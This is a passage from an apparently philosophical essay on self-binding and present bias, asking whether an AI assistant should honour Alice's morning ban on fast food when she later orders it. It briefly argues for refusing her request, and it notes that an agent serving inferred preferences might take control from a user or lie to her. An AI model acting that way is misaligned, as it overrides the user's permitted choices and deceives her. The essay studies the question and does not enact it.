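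Richard Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) is more favourable to enforcement. Holton describes a resolution as an intention a person forms to withstand inclinations she expects to have later. She needs it because temptation often shifts her judgement as well as her desires. By Monday evening the gym-goer may sincerely believe a rest would do her more good. If she reconsiders then, she will be relying on the judgement she expected to go wrong, so it is reasonable for her not to reconsider. For Holton, weakness of will is giving up a resolution too readily.

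Schelling (1980) remarks in *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* that more people succeed in quitting smoking on New Year's Day than on April Fool's Day, which suggests that resolutions have some effect, though he adds that January is also a month of relapses. Bratman agrees that refusing to reconsider is often a good strategy, but people frequently do reconsider, and then they need some other reason to hold firm. An agent that doesn't feel the temptation, such as a crew with wax in its ears or an assistant that never gets hungry, can help at this point because it can easily stick to the original decision.

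### The toxin puzzle

An objection to all these theories is that deciding to do something cannot by itself create a reason to do it. If adopting a foolish plan made it sensible, people could justify doing anything by first deciding to do it.

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) illustrates the objection clearly. A billionaire offers a person a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her in the morning, and she keeps the money whether or not she drinks. She may not hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for backing out. Most people would gladly accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon she will already have the money or not, and drinking will only make her ill. If she can see at midnight that she will not drink, she can hardly intend to,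 so she does not get paid.

McClennen and Gauthier accept that a person who did well to adopt the plan should drink the toxin. Their resolute chooser ends up ill but a million dollars richer, while people who reconsider get nothing. Critics object to the theory because it implies that she has reason to make herself ill after she has received the money.

Bratman's no-regret condition avoids this result. The day after the party, the person who stopped at one glass is glad she did, whereas the person who drank the toxin regrets a day of pointless sickness. His theory therefore supports keeping the plan to stop at one glass and dropping the plan to drink the toxin. But someone who accepts it must give up the million, because she knows at midnight that she will have no good reason to drink.

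Suppose the billionaire in the puzzle relaxed his rules and she hired a nurse to force her to drink, which enabled her to intend to drink. In the afternoon, after the money has arrived, she tells the nurse to go home. Her midnight self wanted the money and never wanted the illness, so enforcement would now benefit neither self. Odysseus, by contrast, needed his crew to actually hold him. An agent has much better reason to enforce an instruction when the earlier self wanted the act itself than when she only needed to be sure beforehand that it would happen.

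Bratman answers the general objection by arguing that a decision counts for someone who cares about governing her life over time. He does not claim that it creates a reason by itself. Decisions can also matter when reasons don't settle a choice. He takes from Jean-Paul Sartre the example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and who cannot rank the two. If the young man decides to stay and then changes his mind, each choice is defensible on its own, but he is drifting between them, and his earlier decision gives him a way to stop.

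According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that prior plans are so important. Someone with a memo to write can safely browse the web for one more second, but not for the whole afternoon. She has to stop early enough to write the memo, but not necessarily at the time she planned. Similarly, the gym-goer has to go often enough, but no single Monday is decisive. This is a fair objection to enforcing every instruction to the letter, but it is less help to someone who excuses herself each Monday by reasoning that one visit makes no difference.

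The objection is weaker against an agent's duty than against a private resolution, because Alice gave an instruction as well as making a decision. If the assistant accepted it, she may have relied on that and made no other arrangements. Accepting someone's request is an ordinary way to take on an obligation. The harder problem is that the person who is owed an obligation can normally waive it.

### Parfit's nineteenth-century Russian

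In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) describes a case in which this waiver may fail. A young Russian with socialist ideals will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he knows that his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise not to consent, even if he changes his mind and asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and regard her husband as only his "corrupted later self". In middle age he loses his ideals. He asks her to let him revoke the document and says that he releases her from her promise.

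Parfit accepts that a person of sound mind can ordinarily release someone from a promise, whatever the promise says. He compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later contrary order. If the general then tells them to disregard that order and retreat, they should retreat. Parfit allows an exception when something clouds a person's judgement. Someone who has promised never to give a friend cigarettes may refuse when the friend begs for one, because addiction is affecting the friend's judgement. Parfit treats extreme pain and Odysseus's temptation the same way.

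The middle-aged Russian's judgement is unimpaired, so his wife can think she is still bound by her promise only if he is, in some sense, not the man she made it to. Parfit thinks she could reasonably believe this. On his view, a person's identity over time involves no deep fact beyond physical and psychological continuity, and the psychological connections between earlier and later parts of a life can weaken. She may feel that she has obligations to two people, and that doing what her husband now asks would betray the young man she married. Only that young man could release her, but he regarded his ideals as essential to him, so once he lost them he would no longer exist to do so. Her position is like that of someone who promised a friend, now dead, to help his children.

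If the older man is like another person, however, the younger one gave away land that somebody else was going to inherit. Parfit himself argues, a few pages earlier, that it is wrong to treat our future selves in ways it would be wrong to treat other people. Elster raised a related doubt about politics in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), stressing that people who write constitutions mostly bind others rather than themselves. The wife might reply that the peasants have a right to the land. That may be a good reason to refuse her husband, but it does not depend on her promise.

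A further difficulty is that decades of marriage may have changed her too, and Parfit says that a promise may bind someone less as their connections to the self who made it weaken. He also says that there are no fixed criteria for when a new self begins. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989), a reply, argues that the example is more complex than he supposes and warns that living in Parfit's world might be far more difficult than he allows.

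The wife's argument does not apply to Alice's instruction about fast food. Alice keeps the same memories, character and ideals between breakfast and dinner, so the same person gives the instruction and withdraws it. On Parfit's account, the instruction still holds at dinner only if temptation clouds her judgement. If her values had slowly changed over many years, her case would be closer to the Russian's, but she might then share the older man's complaint that someone else had decided how she should live.

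### Why the earlier self should be the wiser one

Anyone who appeals to clouded judgement has to show that the earlier self saw more clearly. Schelling came to doubt this even in a case he had first thought easy. In an early film of *Moby Dick*, three sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg with a red-hot iron. Ahab knows what will happen if they leave the wound alone, but he still begs them not to burn him. The sailors seem clearly right, and Ahab later bears them no grudge.

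Schelling imagined thanking the sailors afterwards, but wondered what his thanks would prove, since he would no longer be in pain when he gave them. If he learned that his other leg needed burning too, he might take back his thanks for fear of encouraging the sailors to do it again. He also noticed that he chose cauterisation bravely because he was not about to be burned. He concluded that he did not know how to weigh an hour of agony against the years of life it would save, and could say only that, while he felt no pain, he sided with the Ahab who wanted to live.

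A milder version of this bias affects the gym-goer. On Tuesday the effort is over and the benefit has arrived, so she might be glad she went even if Monday's effort had been worth −10 and had outweighed the benefit. Regret and gratitude are therefore imperfect evidence for Bratman's condition. The person who sets an alarm clock isn't impartial either, because he doesn't yet have to get out of a warm bed when he sets it.

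Elster's test can fail because the self that plans ahead can be the more dangerous one. Schelling mentions young women with anorexia, whose fear of fat has become a phobia. One of them might give an assistant almost the same instruction as Alice, telling it to refuse her whenever she asks for food. If she later asked for a meal, hardly anyone would want the assistant to follow that instruction. Schelling worried that a legal power to bind oneself would be available to Mr Hyde as well as to Dr Jekyll, and that whichever acted first could use it against the other.

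An instruction therefore has no special authority just because it came first. The reasons to follow Alice's are that she gave it calmly, knew the facts, and was describing a temptation she had faced before. She has presumably both eaten the burger and gone without it, so she can also judge from experience. The patient who signs for surgery without anaesthetic may never have felt such pain, and when he begs the surgeons to stop, he knows how it feels in a way he did not when he signed. His earlier consent is therefore weaker than Alice's in one respect, although far more depends on it.

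### Changes that the earlier self did not foresee

The wax that kept the crew from hearing the Sirens also kept them from hearing Odysseus. If he had seen a rock ahead, his frantic signals would have looked like the pleading he had warned them about. In Schelling's less dramatic examples, a smoker who has agreed to pay a forfeit if caught smoking may learn that she is terminally ill or that smoking will not harm her, and someone who has asked the state to revoke his driving licence may need to drive in an emergency.

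Defenders of the earlier commitment can, without giving up their view, make exceptions for cases that the earlier self was not thinking of and would probably have excluded. Bratman adds that plans have levels. A student who plans to become a lawyer may keep that plan but switch from criminal law to another branch when she learns something new, and refusing to switch would be mere stubbornness. If Alice's doctor tells her that the laboratory mixed up her samples, she can drop her ban on fast food and keep her larger plan of looking after her health.

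Someone must then find out whether circumstances have changed. Schelling imagined a contract under which a person agrees to stay in a cell until he has gone thirty days without smoking. If he screams to get out, an inspector comes to find out why, and the contract stands if he only wants a cigarette. A psychiatrist who holds a patient's advance consent to treatment must check the same thing, with much more at stake. Alice's assistant could make a simpler check by asking her what has changed, and it should place the order if she names something she had not allowed for.

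Schelling was more troubled by the danger that other people may press someone into binding herself. A judge in Los Angeles offered probation to a mother convicted of welfare fraud if she agreed to sterilisation. Employers, spouses and parole boards might likewise demand binding promises once the law made them available. An insurer could require Alice to give her assistant the instruction, and her later request for a burger might then be her first free choice in the matter. Schelling recommended only cautious experiments, and thought the risks were smallest where the government does not enforce the promises.

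Whether the earlier commitment should govern also depends on what the agent has to do to uphold it. The crew restrained Odysseus by force, and the surgeons cut a man who was begging them to stop. The Russian's wife only withholds her consent, though her husband loses his estates as a result. Alice's assistant would merely decline to place an order, and she could still walk to the restaurant. If her request is the one she predicted and nothing else has changed, the assistant should refuse it on the earlier-commitment view. She loses little if refusing turns out to be a mistake, but the same argument would not justify locking the front door to keep her from going out.

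## The view that the agent should serve corrected, long-run preferences

Both views described so far choose between Alice's morning instruction and her later request according to which came first. Many behavioural economists think the order is irrelevant, and that the agent should work out what Alice would want if present bias did not affect her and serve that preference, whether she expressed it first, last or never. On this view, her morning instruction is useful evidence of that preference, but the agent has no separate reason to follow it.

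### Setting β to 1

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, propose judging a person's welfare by her "long-run utility". They calculate it by setting β, the present-bias parameter, to 1 in the quasi-hyperbolic model of her preferences. This removes only the extra weight she puts on the present, and keeps her likes and dislikes and her ordinary discount factor, δ. They concede that economists have not agreed on a welfare criterion, but expect this one to prove the best.

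Raising β from 1/2 to 1 makes the gym visit in the earlier example worth −6 + 8 = +2, so the gym-goer should go. The same calculation applies to Alice's meal.

| Option | Value judged some days ahead | Value judged on the day | Value with β set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym visit | +1 | −2 | +2 |
| Fast food | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| Fast food, once Alice learns it is harmless | +3 | +6 | +6 |

The first and last columns always agree on whether an option is worth choosing, because β reduces all costs and benefits equally when they all lie in the future. The criterion therefore usually favours what the person wanted when planning ahead, but it does not depend on that wish. It recommends the gym to a naive person who never asked anyone to hold her to it. It also allows the meal after the doctor's call, with no need to interpret Alice's instruction. Sometimes the earlier self is the impulsive one.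 If a borrower spends a loan on a pleasure worth 6 today and commits herself to repayments that will cost her 8, the criterion counts the loan as a mistake.

The method requires a single number that captures the whole bias, and no such number exists for a hyperbolic discounter. Her ranking of two rewards from a great distance is a poor substitute, because the ratio of their weights approaches 1 as both dates recede. From far enough away, she would rather wait ten extra years for 101 than receive 100 sooner. O'Donoghue and Rabin think that the quasi-hyperbolic model also fits the psychology better, because most of the inconsistency concerns what happens now, though they admit that little evidence compares the two models directly.

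### Why β counts as an error

Economists normally take people's tastes as given, so they need a reason to overrule present bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2005), in *Optimal taxes for sin goods*, describe it as a preference that people "disagree with at every other moment of their lives". If the gym-goer disliked exercise more than most people, she would know it on Sunday as well as on Monday, and the figure for effort would include it. But she gives Monday extra weight only on Monday, and by Tuesday she gives that weight to Tuesday instead.

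Even a very low discount factor δ passes this test, so the criterion does not make a consistent but imprudent person any more prudent.

The weak point in the argument is that, at every other moment, the effort falls on someone else, or at least on the same person at a different time. Schelling's Ahab, for example, bravely chose cauterisation while the iron was still in the fire. Defenders of the criterion reply that distance lets a person weigh effort and benefit evenly. That seems right for a trip to the gym, which she has made before and can imagine well. It is less convincing for severe pain, which people may underrate from a distance.

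How much a person loses through the error depends on the choice. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, imagines a worker choosing an effort level e, which lowers her welfare by ½e² immediately and raises it by e later. She plans e = 1 but, when the time comes, chooses e = β. By the long-run criterion she loses ½(1 − β)², out of a possible ½. With β = 0.5 she loses a quarter of the possible value, but with β = 0.9 she loses only one per cent. An agent that nags her to recover that one per cent could easily do more harm than good.

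### Sin taxes, defaults and private rules

O'Donoghue and Rabin use the criterion to design a tax on potato chips. Suppose a bag costs 1 and does harm worth 2 later. They treat the price as a later cost too, since the shopper will have less to spend on other things. She should buy only if her enjoyment is worth more than 3, but with β = 0.9 she buys whenever it exceeds 0.9 × 3, or 2.7. A tax of (1 − β)/β × 3, about 0.33, raises her threshold to 0.9 × 3.33, or 3, so she buys only when she should.

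A government cannot set a separate tax for every shopper. O'Donoghue and Rabin calculate that if half the population has β = 0.9 and the other half has no bias, the best uniform tax in this example is 14.9 per cent of the price, assuming that enjoyment varies evenly across people. A small tax does unbiased people little harm, because those who stop buying were almost indifferent to buying. The biased shopper who stops was giving up 3, in money and health, for 2.7 of enjoyment. Unbiased people may gain from the tax, because the government returns the revenue equally to everyone and they buy fewer chips than biased people do.

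Defaults can serve a person's long-run preferences. Joining a pension scheme means filling in forms today for a benefit decades away, and a naive employee can put it off indefinitely. If her employer enrols her unless she objects, her reluctance to fill in forms keeps her in the scheme. Thaler and Sunstein call this approach libertarian paternalism, because it steers people towards what they are presumed to want in the long run but lets them choose otherwise.

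Laibson points out that private institutions already restrain people without advertising it. Teachers ban laptops and set early deadlines, and employers make staff clock in. Naive people would not seek out such rules, but they may choose an employer whose staff say they are happy there. In Laibson's model, the staff judge their experience without present bias. An AI assistant that discouraged impulsive orders might attract users in the same way. But Laibson warns that this mechanism fails when the harm comes late, as it does in health and saving. After a month, other users could tell Alice how the assistant had affected their moods, but they would not yet know how it had affected their hearts.

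### Bernheim and Rangel's ranking

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, offer an alternative that ranks options without first calling any choice a mistake. They consider a person's choices together with the conditions in which she makes them, such as the time or how a shop displays the goods. They call one option unambiguously better than a second if she never chooses the second when both are available.

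In the gym example, if the effort stays at 6 and the benefit varies, she plans to go whenever the benefit exceeds 6, but on the day she goes only if it exceeds 12. Going is therefore unambiguously better above 12 and staying at home is unambiguously better below 6, but the method cannot rank them in between. This gap includes the visit with a benefit of 8 and every other visit that she would plan and then skip. Alice's fast food falls in the corresponding gap for the same reason.

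Bernheim and Rangel let an analyst discard a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options, for instance because she misread the gym's opening hours. But on Monday she understands what exercise involves. To discard Monday's choice, the analyst would have to show that the nearness of the effort impairs her judgement, which is the point in dispute. A government can leave such cases alone, but Alice's assistant must either place the order or not.

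### Second-order desires

Another approach is for the agent to serve the desires that a person endorses. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, for things like food or drugs, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one he acts on. A willing addict has the same craving and is content to have it. An agent that followed Frankfurt would help the unwilling addict abstain but would not have that reason to restrain the willing one.

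If Alice says at dinner, "I want a burger, but I wish I didn't", her assistant can side with the wish without appealing to what she wanted this morning or to a discount function. The method also covers hunger and addiction, which setting β to 1 may not correct. But second-order desires can reverse too. At dinner Alice may be happy to want a burger, and the original conflict then recurs between her second-order desires. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only one more desire, so Frankfurt still had to explain why it represents the person. A woman with anorexia may wholeheartedly endorse her wish not to eat.

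What it would mean to correct people's preferences also depends on their attitudes to their own impulses. Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, describes someone who pursues two kinds of reward and discounts the short-term kind much faster. Suppose she multiplies long-term rewards by 0.99 for each period of delay and short-term ones by 0.8. One correction would hold her to the weights she gives today to rewards at each future date. After 20 periods, short-term pleasures would count for only 1.4 per cent as much, relative to long-term rewards, as they do today, and she would in effect give them up. Another correction would multiply both kinds by 0.99 for each period of delay. A pleasure 20 periods away would then count about 71 times as much as before the correction, and she would start planning her life around it.

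In Armstrong's third option, what the agent should do depends on how the person sees her own impulses. If she regards them as a sin, the agent should help her remove them, but if she regards them as a quirk, it should keep her level of indulgence roughly the same and help her get it more efficiently. This seems closest to what most people would want from an assistant, but the agent would need to know a good deal about them.

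### The inner rational agent

In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticize the whole approach of correcting people's preferences. They argue that economists who do this picture a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that causes mistakes, and try to recover what the agent inside wants. They object that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists.

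One of their examples is a cafeteria customer who takes cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when it is not. They ask what he would choose if he had full information, unlimited attention and perfect powers of reasoning. He might still feel more like cake when he sees it first, without making any error of logic. If so, correcting his mistakes doesn't reveal a single underlying preference. Similarly, the gym-goer's −6 and 8 are numbers in a model that an economist fits to her choices. Deleting β gives the economist a simpler model, which need not describe anything she has always wanted.

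The paper *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences partly through their interactions with AI systems, and that it is unclear which layer of those preferences should have authority. This makes the problem harder for an assistant, because if Alice's assistant keeps promoting what it takes to be her long-run wishes, it may help to create them.

A defender of the long-run criterion doesn't have to assume an inner agent, and can say instead that setting β to 1 summarises the judgements the gym-goer makes whenever she chooses in advance. But choosing in advance is also a context, and she judges differently in Monday's context. This defence is strongest for people who have said that they regard their impulses as mistakes. Alice has said this, but most people who buy potato chips haven't.

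### The planner's lack of knowledge

In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009), Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman accept for the sake of argument that true preferences exist. They argue that to discover them, a planner would need to know how biased people are, how the bias varies from person to person, how it interacts with other biases, and what people already do to control themselves. They also object that economists have not shown why the patient preference should be the true one.

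A person's self-control can be enough to make an outside correction too large. Suppose the chip buyer with β = 0.9 has already promised to put 0.33 into a charity box for every bag, which she counts as a later cost like the price. The promise corrects her bias. If the government adds its own charge of 0.33, she buys only when her enjoyment exceeds 0.9 × 3.67, or 3.3, and misses some bags that she would have been right to eat.

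O'Donoghue and Rabin had already conceded that most people know their own interests better than a planner does. They concluded that a planner should almost never tell people what to do, and should instead compare policies under explicit assumptions about who makes which errors. They conjectured that even a 20 to 30 per cent tax on potato chips would do little harm to fully rational people, but called this an open empirical question.

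Their more ingenious answer is to let people reveal their own corrected preferences. The government imposes a high tax on chips but sells, in advance, a one-cent licence that exempts the holder. Someone who thinks beforehand that the chips will be worth their full cost buys the licence. Someone who expects to want them only on impulse does not buy it, and the tax then deters her. The government needs to know much less about people's tastes, because they make the decision themselves at a time when β does not distort it.

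The scheme works perfectly only if people know their future tastes and remember to buy the licence. It also assumes that the error is present bias. A shopper who eats too many chips because she underestimates the harm will underestimate it in advance too, and buy the licence. An assistant can use a similar method more easily by asking Alice each Sunday which meals she wants that week.

### Inferring preferences from behaviour

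An agent that cannot ask people what they want has to infer it from what they do. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions someone who smokes every day and wishes he could quit. A program could predict his smoking perfectly and still be wrong about what he values. Recommender systems that learn from impulsive clicks can make the same mistake.

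Evans and colleagues wrote a program that models many possible people, who differ in their tastes, their beliefs, how steeply they discount the future, and whether they are naive or sophisticated about their discounting. It calculates how likely each would be to take the observed actions, allowing for some random error, then uses Bayes' rule to work out which of them the observed person most probably is.

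In their main example, a woman walks through a small grid of streets that contains a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. She passes up the nearer branch, heads for the café by the shortest route, and at the last moment turns into the second branch, which lies on the way. Her route makes little sense if she simply wanted doughnuts, because the first branch was closer, or if she simply wanted the café, because she didn't go in.

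A naive hyperbolic discounter would walk this way. Suppose, for illustration, that doughnuts are worth 6 to her and the café meal 14, and that she discounts a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + d). The branches are 4 and 5 steps from her starting point and the café is 7. At the start, the nearer doughnuts are worth 6/5, or 1.2, and the meal 14/8, or 1.75, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the second branch, the doughnuts are worth 6 and the meal, two steps further on, only 14/3, or 4.7, so she stops there. A sophisticated discounter would foresee this and take a 9-step route that avoided the second branch, if there were one, because the meal would still be worth 14/10, or 1.4, at the start, which is more than 1.2.

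Evans and colleagues then gave the program three walks by one person, who ended up at the doughnut shop twice and took the longer route to the café once. The program assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café. A version that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and had to treat the café trip as random error. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54 per cent thought she preferred the café.

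That result is too close to an even split to show much, and agreement with human judges would not prove the program right about anyone's preferences. In another of their experiments, people did not know how well informed the walker was. Both they and the program explained her detour more often by a false belief or a taste for the second branch than by temptation, though a single walk is compatible with all three explanations.

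An agent that knows a person's bias exactly may still be unable to infer her long-run preferences from her behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that in almost any environment, very different preferences can produce identical behaviour in a person who discounts hyperbolically, even if the observer has unlimited data and knows her discount function. In the gym example, with β = 1/2, a visit with effort −6 and benefit 8 is worth −2 on the day, and so is a visit with effort −3 and benefit 2. If the chance that she goes depends only on this value, she will skip both equally often. But with β set to 1, the first visit is worth +2 and the second −1, so an agent that serves her long-run preferences should send her to the gym in the first case and leave her at home in the second.

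Watching her on Sunday would help, because she would plan the first visit and not the second. O'Donoghue and Rabin recommend combining choices of this kind, such as a household's credit-card debt, which mostly reflects present bias, and its retirement savings, which mostly reflect longer-term discounting. Abbring and colleagues show why economists need such evidence. In their model, any values of β and δ can fit a person's observed choices exactly, given some set of utilities. Economists can usually narrow the values down by assuming that some circumstance affects only future payoffs, but the estimates remain imprecise. Abbring and colleagues suggest looking directly for reversals and for people's willingness to restrict their later choices.

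### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

These methods all assume something about how people turn preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without such an assumption. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases. The observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation and tries to infer both parts from that.

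They prove that any reward function whatever fits her behaviour. For any set of wants, there is a planner that ignores them and produces just the actions she takes. Alice's orders are therefore compatible with at least these accounts:

- She wants to be healthy but also enjoys burgers, and present bias sometimes gets the better of her.
- She wants exactly what she orders each time, and is perfectly rational.
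- She wants nothing at all and acts from habit.
- Her wants are the reverse of those in the first account, and she systematically acts against them.

When several theories fit the same evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the wants and the planner together. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce Alice's behaviour. The second and third accounts need hardly anything more, so they are among the simplest possible. The last account is about as simple as the first, because it only adds two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the account a sensible friend would give is considerably more complex, because it has to specify all of Alice's biases in detail.

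More observation cannot help, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows everything about Alice's behaviour. The observer also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Evans and colleagues make one when they assume that people discount hyperbolically and otherwise choose fairly well. People make such assumptions all the time when they judge one another, and often agree. Believing Alice when she says she wants to eat healthily also requires one, because her words are behaviour too, and the observer must assume they are sincere.

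An observer might also examine a person's internal reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who stays in a hand. She may want to win money and have calculated the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and have judged from his manner that he will win. She makes the same move either way, but the steps of her reasoning would show which she wants. To apply this to a human being, the observer would still have to know what each process in the brain represents.

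*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues that AI researchers should stop treating preferences as basic. The theorem alone does not require this, but it does mean that an agent cannot discover Alice's corrected preferences just by watching her. Someone has chosen the assumptions behind the correction, and Alice can reasonably ask to see and change them.

Even if the agent inferred a person's preferences correctly, it would still be unclear how it should act on them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an agent that served only a person's underlying preferences would gain by taking control from her whenever she was less than fully rational. They acknowledge that their model leaves out self-determination. Setting β to 1 leaves it out too. By that criterion, not eating the burger is worth the same to Alice whether her assistant openly refuses to order it or falsely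 tells her that the restaurant has closed. Anyone who holds this view therefore needs a further reason to rule out the lie.

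## The view that all of a person's selves count

A fourth view is that the agent should weigh the preferences of all of Alice's selves, much as a trustee weighs the interests of several beneficiaries. At least three of her selves have a stake in the burger. This morning she asked her assistant to refuse it, this evening she wants it, and tomorrow she will have to live with the harm. An agent that follows her latest wish or her earlier commitment sides with one of these selves. An agent that sets β to 1 may follow a standpoint that none of them holds.

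### Temporal neutrality

The moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that a person should care equally about her good at every time of her life, giving distant goods less weight only insofar as they are less certain. John Rawls, who disagreed with Sidgwick about many other things, accepted this. In a passage quoted in *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, he says that when something happens is not in itself a rational ground for caring more or less about it.

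Thomas Nagel defended a similar idea in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Someone who will be in Rome this summer will have a reason to speak Italian then, so she has a reason to study it now, whether or not she feels like it. Nagel argued that if she denies this, she fails to see the present as just one time among others in her life.

For the gym-goer, neutrality gives the same answer as setting β to 1. The visit is worth +2, so she should go. But neutrality is more demanding. The consistent spendthrift, who halves the value of everything for each day of delay, also violates it, because her discount factor δ favours earlier times.

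In a 1983 lecture to the Aristotelian Society, Parfit called caring more about what is close in time "the bias towards the near". In *Reasons and Persons*, he challenged neutrality about time with a different bias, the tendency to care less about pain once it is past. He imagined a patient who wakes in hospital with no memory of the previous day. Either the patient had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday or he will have one hour of it later today. Most people in his place would hope for the ten hours, because they would be over, while a person who was neutral about time would hope for the single hour. If it is reasonable to care less about pain because it is past, it may also be reasonable to care less about pain because it is distant.

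A defender of neutrality can answer that relief about past pain rarely affects what anyone does, whereas the bias towards the near leads people to make their own lives worse. That is a good practical reason to resist the bias, but it does not explain why timing should never matter in itself. Parfit also thought the usual theory of self-interest was unstable, because it lets a person ask why she should give up anything for other people but not why she should give up what she wants now for what she will want later.

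### Adding up the gym-goer's preferences

Sidgwick's neutrality concerns what happens to a person at each time. An agent could instead add up what each self prefers. That calculation is different because each self has preferences about the whole visit.

| Self | Value of going to the gym |
|---|---|
| Sunday, when she plans | +1 |
| Monday, when she would make the effort | −2 |
| Tuesday, when she would feel the benefit | +8 |

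An agent that counted only Sunday and Monday, with equal weight, would get −1 and cancel the visit. If it also counts Tuesday, the total is +7 and she should go. The table is based on the assumption that by Tuesday she no longer minds Monday's effort. If she still minded it in full, Tuesday's figure would be +2 and the total +1, so she should still go. Counting the later self also reverses the result for Alice's burger. The morning (−1) and evening (+2) total +1, but adding the next day (−8) brings the total to −7. Whether the agent should refuse her therefore depends on whether it counts a self who has not yet given it any instruction.

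Simple addition, however, makes the result depend on how early the gym-goer made her plan, which it hardly should. If she had made it on Thursday, four planning selves would each value the visit at +1, and they would outvote Monday without help from Tuesday. Addition also counts Tuesday's well-being three times, once at full value and twice at half. A defender of the view therefore needs a principled way to decide how much each self counts.

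### Pettigrew's weighted average

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, offers the most developed proposal. Pettigrew had spent years wondering whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. In a blog post, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he says that in such cases he should treat himself as "a corporate entity" made up of selves with different values. The present self decides on behalf of them all, like a chief executive who will soon hand over to a successor.

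For each way her life might go, the decision-maker takes the utility that each of her selves would give it, multiplies it by that self's weight, and adds up the results:

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

The weights α are at least 0 and add up to 1. If she is unsure what will happen, she averages U over the possibilities, using only her present beliefs about their likelihood. Pettigrew treats beliefs differently from desires because all her selves want their beliefs to be true, and her present beliefs should already take account of what she learned earlier. Her present desires don't take account of her other selves' desires in the same way.

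His main example is Aneri, who must choose between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. She values independence, so police work does not appeal to her now. But she has read research suggesting that police training makes people value conformity more, and she expects that she would come to like the job very much. Suppose her past and present selves value the police career at 2, her future self in the police would value it at 18, and all her selves would value the conservation career at 6. If her future self has weight α, the police career is worth 2(1 − α) + 18α, or 2 + 16α. This exceeds 6 only if α is more than a quarter. If her past, present and future selves have equal weight, α is a third, so she should join the police.

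Pettigrew does not think rationality requires equal weights. Someone who had to give her self fifty years from now as much say as her present self might feel alienated from her own decisions. Equal weights also favor adapting one's values to one's circumstances. In one of his examples, a person can either make an oppressive society somewhat better or learn to like it as it is. Under equal weights, learning to like it may be the better choice if she would end up contented enough. In *Hidden Desires*, Yu discusses a related problem for theories on which a life goes well when desires are satisfied. These theories seem to imply that satisfying an existing desire is no better than replacing it with an equally strong one and satisfying that.

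To avoid such results, Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves more closely connected to the present self. He borrows the idea from Parfit, who used it to explain the Russian nobleman's case. Selves are connected when they share memories and beliefs, when they have similar values, or when one has benefited from the other's sacrifices. A person may use these considerations to set her weights, but few of them are binding.

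Weights of this kind bring back the problem that the view was meant to settle. If Alice always gives extra weight to her present self, her weights change over time, and her preferences can reverse. Pettigrew accepts such reversals. He imagines someone who pays a little in the morning to get a ticket for *Hamilton* instead of a free one for *In the Heights*, then pays again in the afternoon to swap back. He denies that this makes her irrational, because no other set of preferences would have served her better in every situation she might face. But he is writing about a person who chooses for herself. An assistant that asked Alice for her weights would get different answers in the morning and at dinner, and would have to decide which to use.

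### Putting different selves on one scale

The average makes sense only if a utility of 6 means the same for each self. Utility scales, like temperature scales, have a zero and a unit set by convention. Adding 10 to every utility of the Aneri who joins the police would change none of that self's preferences, but it would make the police career look better. To compare the two careers, Aneri has to fix both the zero and the unit for each self.

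Pettigrew shows that we can't put a person's values before and after a change on a common scale by finding two outcomes whose value to her stays the same, such as eating chocolate or vanilla ice cream. A complete outcome includes her career as well as her ice cream, so its value changes when her attitude to the career does. At most, the difference in value between chocolate and vanilla stays the same, which fixes the scale's unit but not its zero.

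Pettigrew proposes that she compare how much the value she places on one outcome has changed over time with the difference in value she saw between two outcomes at a single time. She might judge that life as a police officer who eats chocolate ice cream has risen in value for her by exactly as much as she once valued chocolate over vanilla. Two such judgements, about outcomes that she doesn't value equally, put both selves' values on one scale. Making them seems possible for someone looking back on a change in herself. It is much harder in advance, when she has to guess, and harder still for an agent that has to rely on her guesses. The answer can also depend on how finely one describes the outcomes, so Pettigrew requires a description that includes everything any of the selves cares about.

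### The test that every self must pass

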